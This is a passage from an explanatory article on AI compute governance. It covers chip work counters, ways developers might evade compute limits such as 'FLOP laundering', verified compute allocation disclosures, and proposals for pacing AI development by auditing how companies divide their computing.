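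When a chip streams a result, it may start sending before it has finished calculating the rest, so the list at the front would be out of date by the time the last of the data left. Petrie and Aarne suggest adding a margin to the chip's own count in advance and stopping the stream if the chip exceeds it. New data would have to wait until the stream ended, to keep it from affecting the output. The margin makes the total slightly too high, but the error doesn't build up as the data passes from chip to chip, because each receiver keeps the highest count instead of adding the counts together.

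The result is an upper limit on the work that could have influenced a model, which may be much more than the work that did. If a chip spends three weeks answering users' requests and then joins a training run without a restart, the model's total includes all three weeks of that work. One small message from an unrelated chip would also add all the work from that chip's session. To avoid this overcounting, developers would have to restart chips between jobs and keep separate jobs from communicating.

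The method can also miss work, such as the failed attempts to generate training text that Petrie and Aarne mention. If a chip generates a thousand solutions to a problem, rejects them all and sends nothing, that work is never added to the model's list, although it was part of the computation used to make the model. A permanent work counter on each chip would include it. If each session recorded the permanent counter at its start and end, an inspector could also check that the sessions covered all the chip's work, as with the four entries above.

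A single compromised device could do more damage here than a single false counter. Petrie and Aarne want the chips to encrypt and authenticate their messages, and the lowest-overhead way is for each sender to share one key with everyone who receives its data. An attacker who broke into one receiver could use the keys stored there to forge messages from the senders that share them, presumably with false lists attached. To reduce this risk, each sender could occasionally sign a hash of its earlier messages with a private key that nobody else has.

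### Data from outside

The lists cover only data from other monitored chips. A developer could therefore train a model up to the limit, save its weights on an ordinary disk, restart the chips, and reload the weights as if they were new training data. The second run's count would begin at zero. Petrie and Aarne call this FLOP laundering and suggest two ways to prevent it.

In one design, an auditor has to explain where outside data came from. The guarantee processor adds the data's hash and size to its list. The auditor inspects the data separately, perhaps by taking random samples and tracing their sources, and signs a statement that people wrote it and that it isn't the output of an earlier run. If the hash in the statement matches the one in the list, the data adds nothing to the total.

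The alternative is a delay, which doesn't require the auditor to understand the data. The developer has to show that the data's hash existed some time before the run, through either a statement from the auditor or an entry in a public blockchain. The right delay depends on the type of evasion. To stop developers from linking runs one after another, the delay might need to last months. Petrie and Aarne calculate that if each run could use up to 10^26 FLOP and outside data had to be three months old, reaching 10^27 FLOP would take at least 30 months. For simultaneous runs in different places, a few seconds might be enough, because chips training one model need to exchange results much faster than that. The guarantee processor could impose such a short delay itself by buffering the data.

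Neither method suits live user requests, which nobody can audit or delay for months. Petrie and Aarne would let in small amounts of unexplained data, as long as the processor recorded how much. At a busy site, the amounts may be large. The example site handles about 40 trillion tokens a month if it serves a model with 100 billion parameters. If users wrote a tenth of those tokens, at roughly four bytes each, their messages would total 16 terabytes a month. The model's weights take up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so 80 copies would fit in that much traffic. Chips that serve users would probably need a different rule from chips that train models, such as a ban on unexplained transfers between the two groups.

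### Verified compute allocation disclosures

Guarantee processors of this kind don't exist yet, and some researchers want companies to start with ordinary software. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report how they divide their computing among uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland wants these disclosures to be a first step towards "pacing", which means deliberately delaying when AI reaches a given level of ability.

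Auditors would have to check the declared uses and rule out undeclared ones, the same two tasks that Baker and colleagues set for treaty inspectors. According to Lifland, nearly every way of slowing AI development depends on both, because a company could otherwise use hidden machines to break the rules. That includes rules that don't mention computing, such as a waiting period before a company uses a new model internally.

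A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, described how such a system could work. Each company would keep a database of everything it runs, measured in GPU-hours (one GPU reserved for one hour). Every entry would give the type of GPU and the time, with further details that depend on the kind of work:

- For research jobs, the entry names the person responsible, the code and the datasets. It also points to any other jobs that this one started and to the AI agent that launched it, if there was one.
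- For work that serves customers, it gives the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the results feed into training. It includes the text of the conversation unless the customer has an agreement that the company won't keep it.
- For the company's internal use of its own models, the entry is similar but points to any research jobs that the model launched.
- For monitoring software, it points to the work being monitored.

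The company then converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalent hours. AI software and human reviewers decide which jobs count as capabilities work, which Dean and Larsen define as anything that helps make AI more capable, even if it also improves safety. The company also estimates how much of its hardware was idle, including spare machines, broken machines and new racks not yet in use. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a company uses 64% of its computing capacity for capabilities research and 19% for serving customers, while 7% is idle.

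The company would publish the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, its estimated error and any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects that it had classed as non-capabilities work, chosen at random but with larger projects more likely to be picked. Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry legal liability, for example by making the breakdown part of a company's financial disclosures.

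Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version would withstand a company determined to cheat. They estimate that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure to misreport. If that means 6% of all computing, it is small compared with the 64% in their illustration but large compared with the limits they have in mind. They estimate that holding capabilities research to 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year, but a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%. They published the plan quickly because they thought it urgent, and say they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

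### What a hardware total would add

The company's own software would write this database, so an auditor has to check whether anything is missing. Work counters would help if every entry listed the job's chips and their counter values at the start and end. An unrecorded job would then leave a gap between a chip's ending value in one entry and its starting value in the next.

Idle time is the clearest case. If the example site reported 7% of its chips as idle, those 700 chips could do 8.8×10^24 FLOP in a year at the site's average speed, which is most of the way to the EU threshold. An auditor could check the report by visiting the racks or studying power bills, but equal counter readings from each chip at the start and end of the period would confirm it with less effort.

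Counters would also show how hard the chips worked, which GPU-hours leave out. An auditor needs this to work out how much computation went into a model. Suppose a company reports that it used 20% of its GPU-hours for training. If its training chips ran at 60% of their peak speed and the others at 35%, the site would average 40%, as in the example, but training would account for 30% of the operations. The auditor would still need GPU-hours to see how the company divides a scarce resource, because a chip that serves users may spend much of its time waiting for data from memory, when it does few operations but isn't available for anything else.

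The two weaknesses that Dean and Larsen emphasise most would remain. The company may use computing outside the company, such as rented machines or another firm that does research on its behalf. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, gives the example of a customer that uses a company's model to generate training data and then sells the data back. On the company's chips, this is ordinary paid work, so the counters would correctly include it in the total for serving customers. The company may also put capabilities work in the wrong category. Dean and Larsen point out that both can happen without deliberate deception, since people under pressure to meet a target tend to interpret unclear cases in their own favour.

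Some wrong labels can be detected from a chip's electrical activity. Kimpson's monitor learns the electrical pattern of declared work and flags anything different, so it could test a claim that a chip was serving users. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But it depends on an initial recording that contains only declared work. If the operator secretly ran training during that recording, the monitor could miss later training. A work counter might prevent this, because the inspector could have the chip run jobs of known size during the recording and check that the counter rose by only the expected amount.

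Counters and current sensors can't be used to determine whether an experiment is meant to make a model safer or more capable, since the chips may do the same arithmetic for both. The rules on which activities to count are also unsettled. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) lists this choice as one of the main challenges for any standard, and warns against rules that discourage companies from managing risks responsibly. For example, if safety tests counted towards a limit, a company would have a reason to do fewer of them.

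AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, because most projects involve some of both and companies know far more about them than regulators do. It therefore suggests requiring companies to use a minimum share of their computing, perhaps 5% at first and 25% later, for safety research, and to publish the results and most of the code. A company that used this share to improve its models would pay the full cost and give the benefits to its competitors, so the auditor would mainly have to check that the company had published the work. However, researchers might avoid testing the company's newest systems so as not to reveal how they work, which would make the safety research less useful.
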